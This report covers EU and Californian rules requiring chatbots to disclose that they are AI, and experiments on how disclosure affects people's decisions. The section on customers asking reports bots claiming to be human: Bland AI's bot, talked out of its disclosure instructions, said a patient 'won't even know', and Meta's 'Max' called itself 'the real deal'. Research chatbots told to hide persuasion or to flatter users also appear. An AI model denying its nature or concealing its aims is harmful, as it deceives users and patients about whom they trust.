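Most of the detail comes from the European Commission, which published its *Draft of the guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* (2026) for consultation on 8 May. On 20 July it approved the content of a revised version, *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026). According to the covering note, *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026), the guidelines would apply only after formal adoption, once all the translations were finished. The law itself took effect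 less than two weeks after the July approval. The Commission's web page *Guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers of AI systems* (2026), last updated on 5 November, describes the guidelines as adopted and offers them in 23 languages. They are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can interpret the Act authoritatively.

The duty falls on the developer, so if a clinic buys a finished chatbot, the company that supplied it must have built the notice in. The clinic takes on the duty if it develops a chatbot, has one developed, or modifies an existing one, for instance with new training data, and then puts it into service under its own name. Placing the duty on developers saves small clinics from having to design a notice. But the Commission makes developers responsible for the system as they supplied it, so it is less clear who would be responsible if a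 clinic switched the notice off.

Four conditions must hold before the duty applies:

1. The system is an AI. Out-of-office emails and simple rule-based replies do not count.
2. The developer intends it to interact with people, which means a two-way exchange. One question and one answer are enough, and the AI may start the conversation.
3. The interaction is direct, so the AI itself communicates with the person.
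4. The other party is a human being and not another machine.

The first condition excludes some systems that people mistake for humans. A third of HeartBot's users remembered the chatbot as a person, but its developers had written its messages in advance. If simple rules had also chosen which message to send, a system like it might fall outside Article 50(1).

The third condition determines whether the rule applies when an AI drafts a message and a person sends it. The rule does not cover customer service staff who use an AI to help them write. It also does not cover AI replies that a human has properly reviewed and sent, if that human is the customer's main contact. The Commission adds that developers must not use the mere possibility of human intervention to avoid disclosure, so a chatbot with a supervisor watching still needs a notice. If a service mixes AI and human replies, the notice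 must cover the specific replies that came from the AI.

The exemption depends heavily on what "properly" means. The European Commission's question-and-answer page, *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, explains what counts as human review under a different duty, which concerns AI-written articles on matters of public interest. It describes a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge, and it rules out spell-checking. If regulators applied that standard to conversations, a receptionist who approved forty AI-written replies an hour would probably not meet it, but the patient would have no way of knowing that a notice was due.

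#### When the AI is obvious

A developer may leave out the notice if it would be obvious to a reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect person that they are interacting with an AI. This description of a person comes from EU consumer law, where it defines the average consumer.

The Commission sets out two steps for identifying that person. The developer first considers the audience, including people who are reasonably likely to use the system even if it is not aimed at them. It then asks how well informed, observant and circumspect an average member of that audience is in the circumstances. The expected level is lower if the audience is likely to include children, elderly people or people with disabilities. The developer must then show that the AI would be obvious to such a person. The Commission limits the exception to cases that leave "almost no doubt".

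This leaves little room for public services. The Commission says that developers can't rely on the exception if the general public, including vulnerable people, can use the system and the AI is less obvious to them. It says helpdesk chatbots, for example, need a notice because customers may think a human wrote the replies. The exception does cover a coding assistant available only to professional developers, and a diagnostic system intended only for trained health professionals. The Commission also rejects an argument that a clinic might make in an American court, that people already know clinics use AI. In its view, people who know that chatbots exist may still not recognise one when they are talking to it. The Turing test results support this, since frequent chatbot users were no better at detecting them.

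A separate exception covers systems that the law authorises for detecting or investigating crime, such as an AI used undercover. It does not cover systems that the public uses to report crimes, so a police chatbot that takes a victim's statement must identify itself as an AI.

#### What counts as a notice

Developers may choose the form of the notice, but people must receive it clearly by the time of their first interaction. It can be a written banner, a greeting from the chatbot or a spoken sentence at the start of a phone call. A distinctive tone is not enough by itself. The Commission also lists several methods that are insufficient when used alone:

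- a statement in the terms and conditions or the documentation
- a watermark or other marking that only a machine can detect
- a vague label such as "assistant", or a human-like presentation that may mislead people
- a general statement such as "Services on this website use AI"
- a technical description such as "this system uses LLMs" (large language models) that does not explain what this means for the user

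Many existing notices would fail on one of these grounds. A general statement that an organisation uses AI does not tell a caller whether she has reached an AI on this call. The Commission does not discuss the sentence "you may be talking to an AI", but the same objection applies to it, and a developer would be unwise to rely on it. Giving the chatbot a human name and photograph would make the problem worse.

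One prominent notice before the first interaction will usually be enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier settings, including health advice, financial advice, insurance, legal assistance and complaints handling, and in conversations where users may be in distress. It also expects them for vulnerable users and for AI companions, to which people may become attached. People stop noticing banners they see all the time, so the Commission asks developers to match the notice to the setting.

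The AI must also disclose what it is whenever someone asks, and whenever the conversation suggests that the person is confused about it. If a patient who scrolled past the banner types "thank you, nurse", the AI should correct her. This part of the guidelines comes closest to the philosophers' concern with understanding, because it requires the AI to respond to misunderstandings that appear after the notice. But the AI can do this only if the patient gives some sign of her mistake.

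National market surveillance authorities do most of the enforcement. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, although authorities can take the size of smaller companies into account. Systems already on the market have until December 2026 to meet a separate duty to mark AI-generated content, but the Act gave existing chatbots no grace period for the duty to say they are AI.

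### Rules for health care

California has a stricter rule for medical settings than for shops. The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies to health facilities, clinics, physicians' offices and group practices that use generative AI to produce written or spoken messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a disclaimer that generative AI produced it, along with clear instructions on how to contact a human health care provider, an employee or another appropriate person.

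Unlike Article 50(1), the act places the duty on the organisation that treats the patient. The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, suggests in its *Analysis of New Requirements for Generative AI Use by Healthcare Entities* that the act may still affect developers, because clinics will want products with the necessary features. The Forum also expects the contact instructions to help patients avoid "doom loops", in which an automated system repeatedly sends them back to where they started. The instructions give patients only part of what they need to know about their alternatives, because a patient cannot learn from a telephone number how long she will wait for a nurse or whether the nurse can deal with the same question.

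The requirement does not apply if a human health care provider reviews the message before the patient receives it, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*, a summary of the current code. A patient could receive two nearly identical messages about her blood test, with only the first labelled because a nurse had read the second. This exemption makes sense if the label is meant to warn patients that nobody has checked the message, but less sense if patients have an interest in knowing who wrote it.

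The act applies to particular kinds of organisation, and a company that sells a wellness app directly to the public is not obviously one of them. The act may therefore not require a disclaimer when someone asks such an app about chest pain, although it would require one if a clinic's chatbot gave the same advice.

In September 2026, California passed a further act, AB 1979, sponsored by the California Nurses Association. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), a page on a legislative tracking site, lists the disclaimer and contact instructions among the act's requirements. That is a mistake. The legislature's own digest, reproduced on the same page and in CalMatters' *AB 1979* (2026), attributes both to existing law. AB 1979 mainly restricts what an AI may do:

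- A clinic or other covered organisation may not use AI to perform independently any clinical function that the law reserves for licensed professionals.
- It may not use AI to direct unlicensed staff in performing such a function.
- When the output of an AI system informs a patient's care, the organisation must take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional can still exercise independent judgement.

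The rules exempt communication that involves no professional judgement, such as reminders, updates to a patient's records and help finding information. Most California acts signed in 2026 take effect on 1 January 2027, and this one should too.

The act could affect the woman with the severe headache more than any notice would. If deciding whether she needs to go to hospital is a licensed function, the act bars a California clinic from leaving that decision to an AI, even if she knows and agrees. The later stages of Utah's pilot, in which an AI renews prescriptions and doctors check only a sample, would probably be unlawful in a California clinic for the same reason. Much will depend on how regulators distinguish professional judgement from help with finding information, since a chatbot that explains the warning signs of a brain bleed does something close to both.

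An earlier version of the bill was stricter about AI that advises professionals, and would have required organisations to ensure that certain kinds of clinical decision never rested solely on an AI's output. The final version requires only reasonable steps to preserve the professional's ability to judge, so a doctor who agrees with the AI every time may still comply. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) records a neutral position on the 2 July version.

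AB 1979 also extends California's medical privacy law to businesses that offer consumers a health care chatbot. The definition covers generative AI that gives human-like responses, is marketed as supporting health services, and uses a person's health information to do so. The wellness app may therefore have to protect what the user tells it about her chest pain, but the act does not require it to disclose that it is an AI.

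Assembly member Mia Bonta, who wrote AB 1979, also introduced AB 489 in 2025. AB 489 was meant to apply California's ban on falsely implying a health care licence to developers and organisations whose AI uses a professional's title or similar terms. It directly addresses the "nurse line" problem, because the word "nurse" can mislead a patient even if nobody tells her that the nurse is human.

*AI disclosure in healthcare* (Knutsson, 2026), an overview published in January, reports that Utah's HB 452 requires mental health chatbots to disclose clearly that they are AI. Two other Utah laws, SB 149 and SB 226, extend disclosure requirements to regulated occupations, including health professionals. Knutsson found no single federal law that requires broad disclosure of AI in American health care.

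In Europe, Article 50(1) applies to health chatbots as it does to others, and some lawyers and doctors want hospitals to do more. In *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics*, an Italian medico-legal review, Santangelo, De Angelis and colleagues (2026) argue that a patient needs to know whether a machine is answering her and how to reach a qualified professional, the same two things that California requires. They also warn that a chatbot can give accurate answers and still steer a patient, for example by leaving out one of her options when discussing pregnancy. A label saying that the chatbot is an AI would not alert her to the omission.

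### What happens when a customer asks

The duty to answer truthfully matters because a customer who suspects she is talking to an AI will often ask. Whether she gets a truthful answer depends on the model, the organisation's instructions to it, and sometimes the conversation.

Wired journalists tested several products in 2024, and two California committees drew on the results when they examined AB 410. In one test, the journalists used Bland AI's customer service voice bot in a mock call from a dermatologist's office. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *Bots* (2025) reports that the bot had instructions to disclose that it was an AI, but the testers easily got it to claim to be human. When they suggested that a patient called Jessica might feel uncomfortable talking to an AI, it told them that she "won't even know". It changed its answer only after they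 prompted it to think about its ethical standards.

In a similar role-play, OpenAI's voice bot agreed to simulate a call to a teenage patient but consistently denied being human.

The journalists also tried the celebrity chatbots that Meta had added to Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. A label below each character's picture read "AI by Meta", and a disclaimer stated that AI had generated the messages. When they asked Max, a character based on the chef Roy Choi, whether it was an AI, it replied that it was "the real deal, baby!" and a private chef. Repeated questions did not change its answer. Meta responded by pointing to the labels.

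Max shows why a label and a truthful answer are separate safeguards. A user who sees the label and then hears a confident denial may reasonably think that a human has taken over. Under California's 2018 law, Meta's label would probably have protected the company even if Max had been selling something. The label would not be enough under the EU guidelines, which also require the AI to disclose what it is when someone asks. AB 410 would have required a truthful answer too.

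These were a few informal tests of products that have since changed. They show that an AI can deny being one, but not how often this happens. In the Turing test experiments, models told to adopt a human persona fooled most of the people questioning them, who were free to ask directly whether they were talking to an AI. An organisation that tells its chatbot to be Sophie from customer care may therefore get false answers without asking for them. The case of Bland's bot suggests that telling a chatbot to say it is an AI may not be reliable either, if a user can talk it out of doing so.

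For developers in the EU, this makes the duty to disclose when asked harder to meet than the duty to display a banner. An inspector can check a banner in a minute because it is a fixed part of the screen. When asked, however, the system has to answer truthfully under every persona a deploying organisation might choose and however a customer phrases the question, and a developer can test only some of these cases.

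### How well the AI performs

None of the EU and California rules requires an organisation to tell people how good its AI is. The 2018 bot law requires only disclosure that a bot is a bot. AB 3030 requires a disclaimer and a way to reach a human, but no comparison of the AI with a human. Under Article 50(1), the notice must inform people of the "artificial, non-human nature" of what they are dealing with, and the Commission's sample wording is "You are interacting with an AI system". An organisation could use that wording whether its chatbot misses one brain bleed in a thousand or one in ten.

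This fits poorly with the purpose of the EU rule. The Commission explains that the notice should help people make informed decisions about an AI's output, avoid relying on it too much and calibrate their trust, which means matching it to how reliable the AI is. A caller who becomes more cautious when she learns that she is talking to an AI will be equally cautious whether the system outperforms nurses or performs far worse.

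There are practical reasons to require a service to disclose only that it is an AI. That fact is the same for every customer and takes almost no effort to disclose, while the system's accuracy varies with the task and the patient and may change when the developer updates the model. A legislature that required accuracy figures would also have to decide who measures accuracy and by what standard. Being told that the service is an AI at least gives customers a reason to ask questions or look for a human.

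EU consumer law might go a little further. It prohibits businesses from misleading consumers about the main characteristics of a product or service, and requires them to explain those characteristics before a consumer signs a contract. The Commission says that the use of AI may be such a characteristic in a subscription chatbot or a virtual coaching service, even when the AI is obvious. A lawyer could argue that the accuracy of a paid symptom checker is also a main characteristic, since customers are paying for it. The Commission has not said this, and the duty to explain would not help people who use a free helpline without signing a contract.

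AB 1979 deals with competence by reserving some work for licensed people. This protects patients from a bad AI without requiring them to judge it, but also prevents them from using a good one for that work. AB 1979 sets no standard of accuracy for work that needs no licence, such as helping a patient find information.

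## How people act once they are told it is an AI

Telling people that a service is an AI helps only if they act on it, such as by checking the advice, asking for a nurse or hanging up. Researchers have tested how people respond by disclosing the AI to some of them, concealing it from others and comparing the two groups. Disclosure eliminated most sales in the best-known experiment but changed almost nothing in several recent ones.

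### Sales and dispatch calls

*Machines vs. Humans* (Xueming Luo, Siliang Tong and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known experiment, in which more than 6,200 customers were randomly assigned to receive a highly structured sales call from either a chatbot or a human worker. When the chatbot did not identify itself, it sold as much as proficient workers and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When it identified itself before the conversation began, purchases fell by more than 79.7 per cent, to about the level of inexperienced workers.

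Customers who knew they were talking to a bot were curt with it, and their calls were much shorter. They thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Luo and colleagues attributed the drop in sales to a subjective bias against machines, since the same bot sold well when it didn't disclose that it was an AI. Customers who had used AI before reacted less strongly. In *Chatbots can help improve sales* (2020), a press release from his university's Fox School of Business, Luo traced people's wariness of robots to films like *The Terminator*, but this is a guess, not a result of the experiment.

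The drop was also smaller when the bot disclosed its identity later. A customer told at the start can judge only by the label, while one told later can also judge by the conversation. But by then she has spent time on the call and may find it awkward to back out. Luo and colleagues present late disclosure as a way for companies to protect sales. In the EU, it would now violate Article 50(1), which requires the notice by the first interaction.

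Xu, Dai and Yan (2026), in *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, found a much smaller effect among 11,000 truck drivers registered with YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches trucks with loads. A voice chatbot rang the drivers, asked whether they still drove a certain route and offered them a load. In the control group it called itself the company's dispatcher, and roughly 85 per cent of drivers responded. In the disclosure group it first introduced itself as the company's AI customer service, and the response rate was about 11 percentage points lower. The online appendix shows no significant change in the length of the calls or in the drivers' intention to accept an order. Perhaps most of the drivers who hung up on the chatbot would have turned down the load anyway.

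Other groups heard a bot that said "um" and "uh" and used interjections such as "super!", which made drivers more likely to respond and to accept an order. When this bot disclosed that it was an AI, it did about as well on responses as the plain, undisclosed bot, and better on orders. UNC Kenan-Flagler Business School's *Making voice chatbots more effective by design* concludes that companies can be honest without losing performance, and describes the gains as similar with or without disclosure. That is true of orders, but the appendix shows that disclosure still lowered the human-sounding bot's response rate by about 5.5 percentage points.

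Making the bot sound more human also raises a problem for consent. Drivers told the human-sounding bot more about themselves, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign of greater trust. If the bot's hesitations worked partly by making drivers doubt or forget that they were talking to a machine, the hesitations also weakened the effect of the company's notice.

The truck-driver paper appeared in January 2026, but YunYou had adopted the human-sounding voice by December 2022, so the calls date from before most people had used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

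### Chatbots that argue and advise

People who use a chatbot today often know it is an AI. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports a test of disclosure on 1,500 UK adults in the last week of July 2026, just before Article 50 took effect. Participants gave their opinion on one of 60 policy issues before and after exchanging two to six messages with a chatbot that argued for a particular policy. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to persuade with facts and evidence and to hide that it was trying to persuade.

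Support for the policy rose by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale among people who saw no label. It rose by 13.1 points among those who saw a card before the chat and a banner throughout it, both labelling the chatbot as AI. The experiment was large enough to rule out a label effect of more than 3.7 points in either direction. The label also made no difference to how warmly people felt towards the chatbot or how manipulative they thought it was.

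A third group saw the same label along with the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to conceal its purpose. Support in this group rose by 6.3 points, about half as much. These participants argued back more, found the conversation more manipulative and favoured stronger penalties for the campaign behind it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed the purpose, the method and the concealment together, so they can't tell which made the difference.

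The AI label probably failed because people already knew they were talking to an AI. In every group, 98 to 99 per cent said afterwards that they had been talking to an AI chatbot, and 29.5 per cent of the group without a label remembered seeing one. Everyone also had to send at least two messages, so the study could not measure whether people would refuse to talk to an AI at all, as Luo's customers and the truck drivers could.

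*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports that labels did not make written messages about public policy less persuasive. *Beyond the Assigned Label* found no effect of telling people that a mental health chatbot was an AI, but it had only 187 participants and could easily have missed a modest effect.

In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 participants each discuss a real quarrel of their own with a chatbot instructed to treat whatever they had done as reasonable and justified. A banner stating that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect on anything the researchers measured. A stronger banner warned that the chatbot might agree with users even when they were wrong. People who saw this warning trusted the chatbot less and were less likely to say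 they would return to it, but they were just as convinced that they had been in the right and no more willing to make up with the other person.

The two experiments got different results for disclosures that went beyond identifying the chatbot as an AI, and the wording may explain part of this. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr told people what the chatbot was about to do to them, while Ibrahim and colleagues told them what it *might* do. Flattery may also be harder to discount than a political argument. Ibrahim and colleagues cite earlier work in which flattery influenced people even when they recognised it as insincere.

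### Medical advice and messages to patients

In most of the medical experiments, participants read an exchange between a patient and an adviser and then rated the advice. Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024), in *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, showed 2,280 people the same answers to questions on topics such as quitting smoking and acid reflux, and attributed them to a doctor, an AI, or an AI whose work a doctor had reviewed. Participants rated the advice as less reliable and less empathetic when told an AI had any part in it, but no harder to understand. In the second experiment, which used a representative UK sample, they were also less willing to follow it, by about a third of a standard deviation.

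ChatGPT had drafted every answer and a doctor had edited it, so the third label was roughly true, yet people marked the advice down as much for that label as for the AI label. Saving a link was the only action participants could take, and despite the lower ratings, about as many saved a link to the AI service (18.5 per cent) as to the doctors' service (19.3 per cent).

Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, surveyed 1,502 American adults in July 2025. Advice scored 3.53 out of 5 for credibility when it came from a named human nurse, 3.13 from an "AI nurse" and 3.21 from ChatGPT. Ratings of whether the patient should follow the advice differed less, at 3.36 out of 4 for the human nurse, 3.20 for the AI nurse and 3.22 for ChatGPT. Accurate advice that went against common sense lost almost as much credibility as advice from an AI did. Participants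 who were more sceptical of doctors and medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent.

Patients may also be less willing to see a doctor who uses AI in the background. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence*, a study of 1,276 adults, willingness to book an appointment scored 3.61 for a doctor who did not mention using AI, 3.32 for one who mentioned using it for administration, and 3.16 for one who mentioned using it for diagnosis.

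People sometimes miss the notice. König, Podszun and colleagues (2026), in *Perceptions of AI‐generated informational texts and effects of the source*, gave 774 German adults a short text about nutrition that ChatGPT had written. For half of them, a sentence directly below the text said so. The sentence made no difference to their trust in the text or their intention to act on it, but only 41.5 per cent of the people shown it noticed it. People with more education and more knowledge of nutrition were more likely to notice, so a clinic that puts its notice at the foot of a message may inform mainly its better-educated patients. In Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment, which used a card and a permanent banner, 97.8 per cent remembered the label.

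*Ethics in Patient Preferences for Artificial Intelligence–Drafted Responses to Electronic Messages* (Cavalier, Goldstein and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to the case in which an AI drafts a message and a person sends it. In late 2023 the researchers asked 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee at Duke University Health System, in North Carolina, to rate replies to three imagined messages about a repeat prescription, a side effect, and a scan that might show cancer. An AI wrote some of the replies and clinicians wrote the others. Each reply was labelled as written by an AI, labelled as written by a human, or left unlabelled, and some of the labels were false.

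Respondents rated replies written by AI 0.30 points higher than those written by humans on a five-point satisfaction scale. Labelling a reply as AI lowered its rating by 0.09 points, and the effect was no larger when the reply concerned a possible cancer than when it concerned a prescription. Since the effects of authorship and label did not significantly interact, a labelled AI reply would still score about 0.2 points higher than an unlabelled human one. The share of respondents who were satisfied was 78 per cent for replies labelled as AI and 81 per cent for unlabelled ones.

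Patients rated unlabelled replies about the same as replies with a human label, which suggests that they assume a person wrote a message unless told otherwise. In a follow-up survey, Cavalier and colleagues asked which of five disclosures people liked best. The most popular, with a third of first choices, was "This message was written by Dr. T. with the support of automated tools". It names the doctor as the author and does not mention AI, so it would mislead patients if an AI wrote the message and Dr T. only glanced at it.

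### Finding out late, or never being sure

Experiments usually disclose the AI at the start or not at all. Luo's experiment with late disclosure is the main exception, but it measured sales, not how people felt about not being told sooner. ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026) gives one anecdote, in which a Brisbane radio host took several minutes to realise that "Daniel", who had rung her about property, was not a person. By her account, the system did not initially disclose that it was an AI or that it was recording the call.

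There is slightly more evidence about people who remain unsure. *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which people played games of trust and cooperation, sometimes against a player who let an AI make their decisions. Players who knew an AI was deciding were less trusting and cooperative, and everyone ended up worse off. Players who were unsure whether an AI was deciding behaved normally. If the same is true of services, people told "you may be talking to an AI" would behave as though they had reached a human, and an organisation would have little commercial reason to replace that notice with a definite one.

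### Why the results differ

How people react to the notice depends largely on what they believed before it. Someone who answers the phone and hears a fluent voice will usually assume it belongs to a person, so the disclosure surprises them, while a chat user who gets four neat paragraphs in three seconds has probably guessed already. A label that tells people only what they already know cannot change what they do, so the lack of change doesn't show that they don't care whether they are served by an AI.

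The date of a study probably matters for the same reason, and also because people have become used to AI. Even in 2019, Luo's customers with previous experience of AI minded disclosure less. But the studies are hard to compare over time, because the early ones with large effects used unsolicited phone calls and the recent ones with no effect used online chats that people were paid to join. Any drop in the effect could come from the change from phone to chat. Landrum's participants still rated the nurse higher in 2025, so familiarity has not removed the preference for a human adviser.

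People also respond differently depending on what they have to decide. Hanging up on a cold caller is easy, whereas a paid participant who has already started a conversation responds mainly to what the chatbot writes. What the AI label is compared with matters too. Reis and colleagues compared it with a doctor's name, while König and colleagues compared it with no source at all. A doctor's name adds credibility, so some of the apparent penalty for AI may reflect extra trust in doctors.

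People do not always take an AI label as a sign of lower quality. Choi, Ghose and colleagues, in *When AI Disclosure Backfires*, studied 152,634 users of a car-selling website in Asia, which showed some of them summaries of other customers' reviews. Where a summary listed both strengths and weaknesses, adding the label "AI-generated" raised requests for a dealer appointment from 2.5 to 3.0 per cent but halved purchases, from 0.10 to 0.05 per cent. The researchers think shoppers assumed that an AI had read many reviews, and so gave more weight to the praise when deciding whether to look at a car and to the complaints when deciding whether to buy one for about $62,000. The purchase figures rest on a few dozen sales in each group. *Do Consumers Respond Positively to ChatGPT Aided Ads* reports that consumers responded better to adverts that disclosed ChatGPT's part in writing them.

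### What a drop in uptake shows

Suppose an experiment finds that four out of five customers who would have bought from an unidentified caller refuse once they know it is a bot. This suggests that they care whether the caller is a bot. A company that doesn't tell them gets their agreement by withholding something that would have changed their answer, so on the authorisation view they never agreed to deal with an AI. Such an experiment could also help a patient prove in court that disclosure would have changed her decision. Unlike her own testimony, the result does not depend on hindsight, but it shows what people in general do, not what she would have done.

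The same experiment also supports an argument for not telling customers. Luo's bot sold as well as proficient workers, but customers who knew it was a bot wrongly thought it less knowledgeable. If the woman with the severe headache hangs up on an AI that would have sent her to hospital, and goes to bed instead, the notice has harmed her. An organisation that knows its AI is good might therefore think it kinder to say nothing.

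Opponents of disclosure can point to other harms. In an experiment with 334 people described in PsyPost's *Deceptive AI interactions can feel more deep and genuine than actual human conversations*, participants who believed they were talking to an AI wrote shorter replies and felt less close to their partner, whether or not the partner really was an AI. A patient who writes less about her symptoms gives a medical chatbot less information, so telling her it is an AI could make its advice worse as well as less welcome. Scientific American's *People Don’t Learn to Trust Bots* describes a similar trade-off between transparency and cooperation in a game between people and bots. An AI also sometimes serves people better than a human does. Chicago Booth, the University of Chicago's business school, reports that when Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel randomly assigned 70,000 job applicants to AI or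 human interviewers, those interviewed by the AI were more likely to receive an offer, so an applicant who refused an AI interview out of prejudice might have missed out on a job.

#### Replies to the claim that the fact mattered

An organisation does not have to disclose a fact merely because it would change people's behaviour. If some customers hung up on learning that a caller was an immigrant, nobody would conclude that call centres should announce where their staff were born. A fact is legally material if a reasonable person would find it significant, and many people can act on a prejudice that is unreasonable. This objection is a good one, but the comparison is imperfect. Immigrants have a claim not to suffer from customers' prejudice, and on most views a chatbot does not. Whether medical advice comes from a human or a machine also affects things a patient may reasonably care about,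 such as who is responsible for the advice and whether anyone has listened to her.

The drop may also be partly a reaction to the announcement itself. People expect callers to mention what is relevant, so a bot that opens by saying it is a bot may seem to be giving a warning. The announcement may also remind people of automated sales calls and scams. If so, a less abrupt disclosure would have a smaller effect.

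If uptake does not drop after people are told that a service is an AI, that is some evidence that the fact is immaterial to them, but it is not proof. A patient may want to know that an AI wrote her test results and still be content to read them, as most of the Duke respondents were. She would have no claim for damages, but on Manson and O'Neill's theory she would still have a complaint if the clinic had deceived her.

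#### Replies to the argument for silence

Luo and colleagues call their bot competent because it sold a lot. Sales measure its value to the company, but not whether customers needed what they bought, and some of those who refused may have been better off. Similarly, people whose opinions moved less after they learned the purpose of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's chatbot lost nothing they had asked for. The argument for not telling customers that they are dealing with an AI requires evidence that the AI is good *for the customer*, and the two calling experiments do not provide it.

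If people are mistaken about the AI, an organisation can correct them. A clinic whose AI catches as many brain bleeds as its nurses could say so. If it keeps quiet, it is treating the patient's likely refusal as a reason not to inform her, as the neurosurgeon in Canterbury and the obstetrician in Montgomery did. Neither court accepted that reason. A correction works only if people believe it, though, and Ibrahim's results are a reason for caution, because a banner changed what people thought of the chatbot without changing its effect on them.

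People may also prefer a human for reasons that have nothing to do with accuracy. Someone who rings a helpline after a death may want a person to hear about it. Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found in experiments that AI debt collectors got people to repay less than human callers did, which they partly explain by suggesting that borrowers may feel bound by a promise to a person but not by one to a machine. These preferences are not errors that evidence of an AI's accuracy would correct. Some people have the opposite preference. Landrum's medical sceptics might trust the advice more if they knew it came from an AI, so they too would lose out if nobody told them.

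The use of AI may also be hard to hide, because customers ask, guess or read about it in the news. Once they know that a clinic hides its AI, they may start to doubt its nurses as well. None of these experiments lasted long enough to measure that effect. The benefit of hiding the AI can be small. At Duke, telling patients lowered satisfaction by three percentage points, which was less than the AI's better replies raised it.

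The argument for withholding the notice applies only when a caller urgently needs help, the AI has proved at least as good as the available staff, and no human will be free for hours. A notice could then harm her health by prompting her to hang up. But the organisation controls much of that risk through its wording. It can put the notice in the same sentence as an offer to start at once, explain that the AI can send her to a doctor, and say how long the wait for a nurse is. It should try such wordings and find that they fail before claiming that only deception will keep people on the line.

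### How to tell the two explanations apart

The medical experiments cannot settle the dispute, because the advice in them was sound. Reis and colleagues had a doctor check every answer, and even Landrum's counterintuitive advice was accurate. When all the advice is good, any extra caution looks like a mistake. A fair test would include some bad advice and measure whether the label helps people reject it. A label that made people equally wary of good and bad advice would not help them tell the two apart, but the caution would be useful if it led them to check the advice and catch the errors.

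Researchers also need to know what happens to people who leave when told they are dealing with an AI. A clinic could randomly vary how it tells callers about the AI and then follow all of them, including those who hung up. The drop in uptake would have done little harm if those who hung up soon reached a nurse and did just as well, but a great deal of harm if they gave up on getting help and fell ill.

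A further group could receive the notice along with accurate figures comparing the AI with the nurses. Suppose that 30 per cent of callers hang up after the plain notice and only 5 per cent after the notice with figures. Most of the refusals would have come from a false belief about quality, and the remedy would be more disclosure. If 28 per cent still hung up after understanding and believing the figures, they would be doing so because they prefer a person. Grabe and Lübke (2025), in *Justification for AI Use*, have registered a related field experiment in which an AI phones people to arrange appointments for a technology company and either does or does not add a sentence justifying its use. It will show whether a reason makes people more accepting, but a reason can persuade people without giving them a correct belief about how well the AI performs.

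The most direct test would be to tell people afterwards and let them undo what they did. Researchers could tell customers who had unknowingly bought from a bot that it was an AI and offer them a free cancellation. They would make the same offer to customers who had bought from a person, since some people cancel regardless of who sold to them. If the two groups cancelled equally often, the seller being an AI mattered little to the bot's customers. If many more of the bot's customers cancelled, even after seeing evidence that it had served them well, the company could not claim that hiding the AI had merely kept them from making a mistake. Article 50(1) makes it hard to conceal the AI lawfully in the EU, even for a time. Volunteers could agree beforehand, as in a placebo trial, that they might reach either a person or an AI. On Petrova's account, such a warning might not spoil the experiment,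 because people who are unsure tend to behave as they normally would.

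## How well people judge an AI's competence

People who know that an AI is serving them can still trust it too little or too much. Algorithm aversion means preferring a human to an algorithm that performs as well or better. Algorithm appreciation means giving more weight to advice from an algorithm than to the same advice from a person, which may be reasonable if the algorithm is good. Overtrust means relying on a system more than its accuracy justifies.

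### Losing confidence after an error

In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed 20 studies that compared human forecasts with statistical ones, and the statistical ones did better. In a later analysis of 136 studies, the advantage was about 10 per cent. People still often preferred the human forecaster. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) tested whether people lose faith in an algorithm when they see it make mistakes.

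In the first experiment, 361 people acted as admissions officers for a business school and predicted how well real students had done on the course. Some watched a statistical model make 15 predictions and saw the right answer after each. Others made the predictions themselves, did both, or skipped this stage. Everyone then chose whether their own predictions or the model's would determine a bonus of up to $10.

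In one experiment by Dietvorst and colleagues, a model's predictions would have earned participants $1.78 on average, compared with $1.38 for their own. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to choose it than people who had not, and this held even for most of those who had seen it outperform them. The researchers found the same pattern when participants ranked American states by airline passengers, a task on which people's errors were almost twice as large as the model's. They found it again when participants chose between the model and another participant, which is closer to a caller's choice between an AI and a nurse.

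Watching the model make forecasts lowered people's confidence in it in all four experiments that tested this. Watching a human forecaster lowered confidence in the human in only one, although the human made larger errors. The model's forecasts in the admissions task were off by about 22 percentiles on average, which would have disappointed anyone hoping for precision. People seem to forgive such errors more easily when another person makes them.

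Callers to an AI medical helpline see an unrepresentative sample of its errors. A patient may never learn whether the advice about her headache was right, but she notices at once if the AI gets her date of birth wrong. If visible errors drive people away, an AI could lose callers over mistakes that have little to do with its medical accuracy.

Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, tested how people react to errors by a newer kind of system, which draws diagrams from written instructions. The 577 participants watched it attempt ten diagrams and fail at one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it themselves and earn 50 cents if it drew the diagram correctly. The average bid was 27 cents after one error, 24 after three and 21 after five.

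Errors made people bid less, but the bids changed little with the tool's quality. If the tool had kept succeeding at the rate people had just seen, a try would have been worth 45 cents after one error and 25 after five. People therefore undervalued the good tool far more than the bad one. Part of the gap may come from caution about losing money or doubt about their ability to write the instructions. The experiment offered no human alternative, so it shows that people judged the tool's value poorly, not that they preferred a human.

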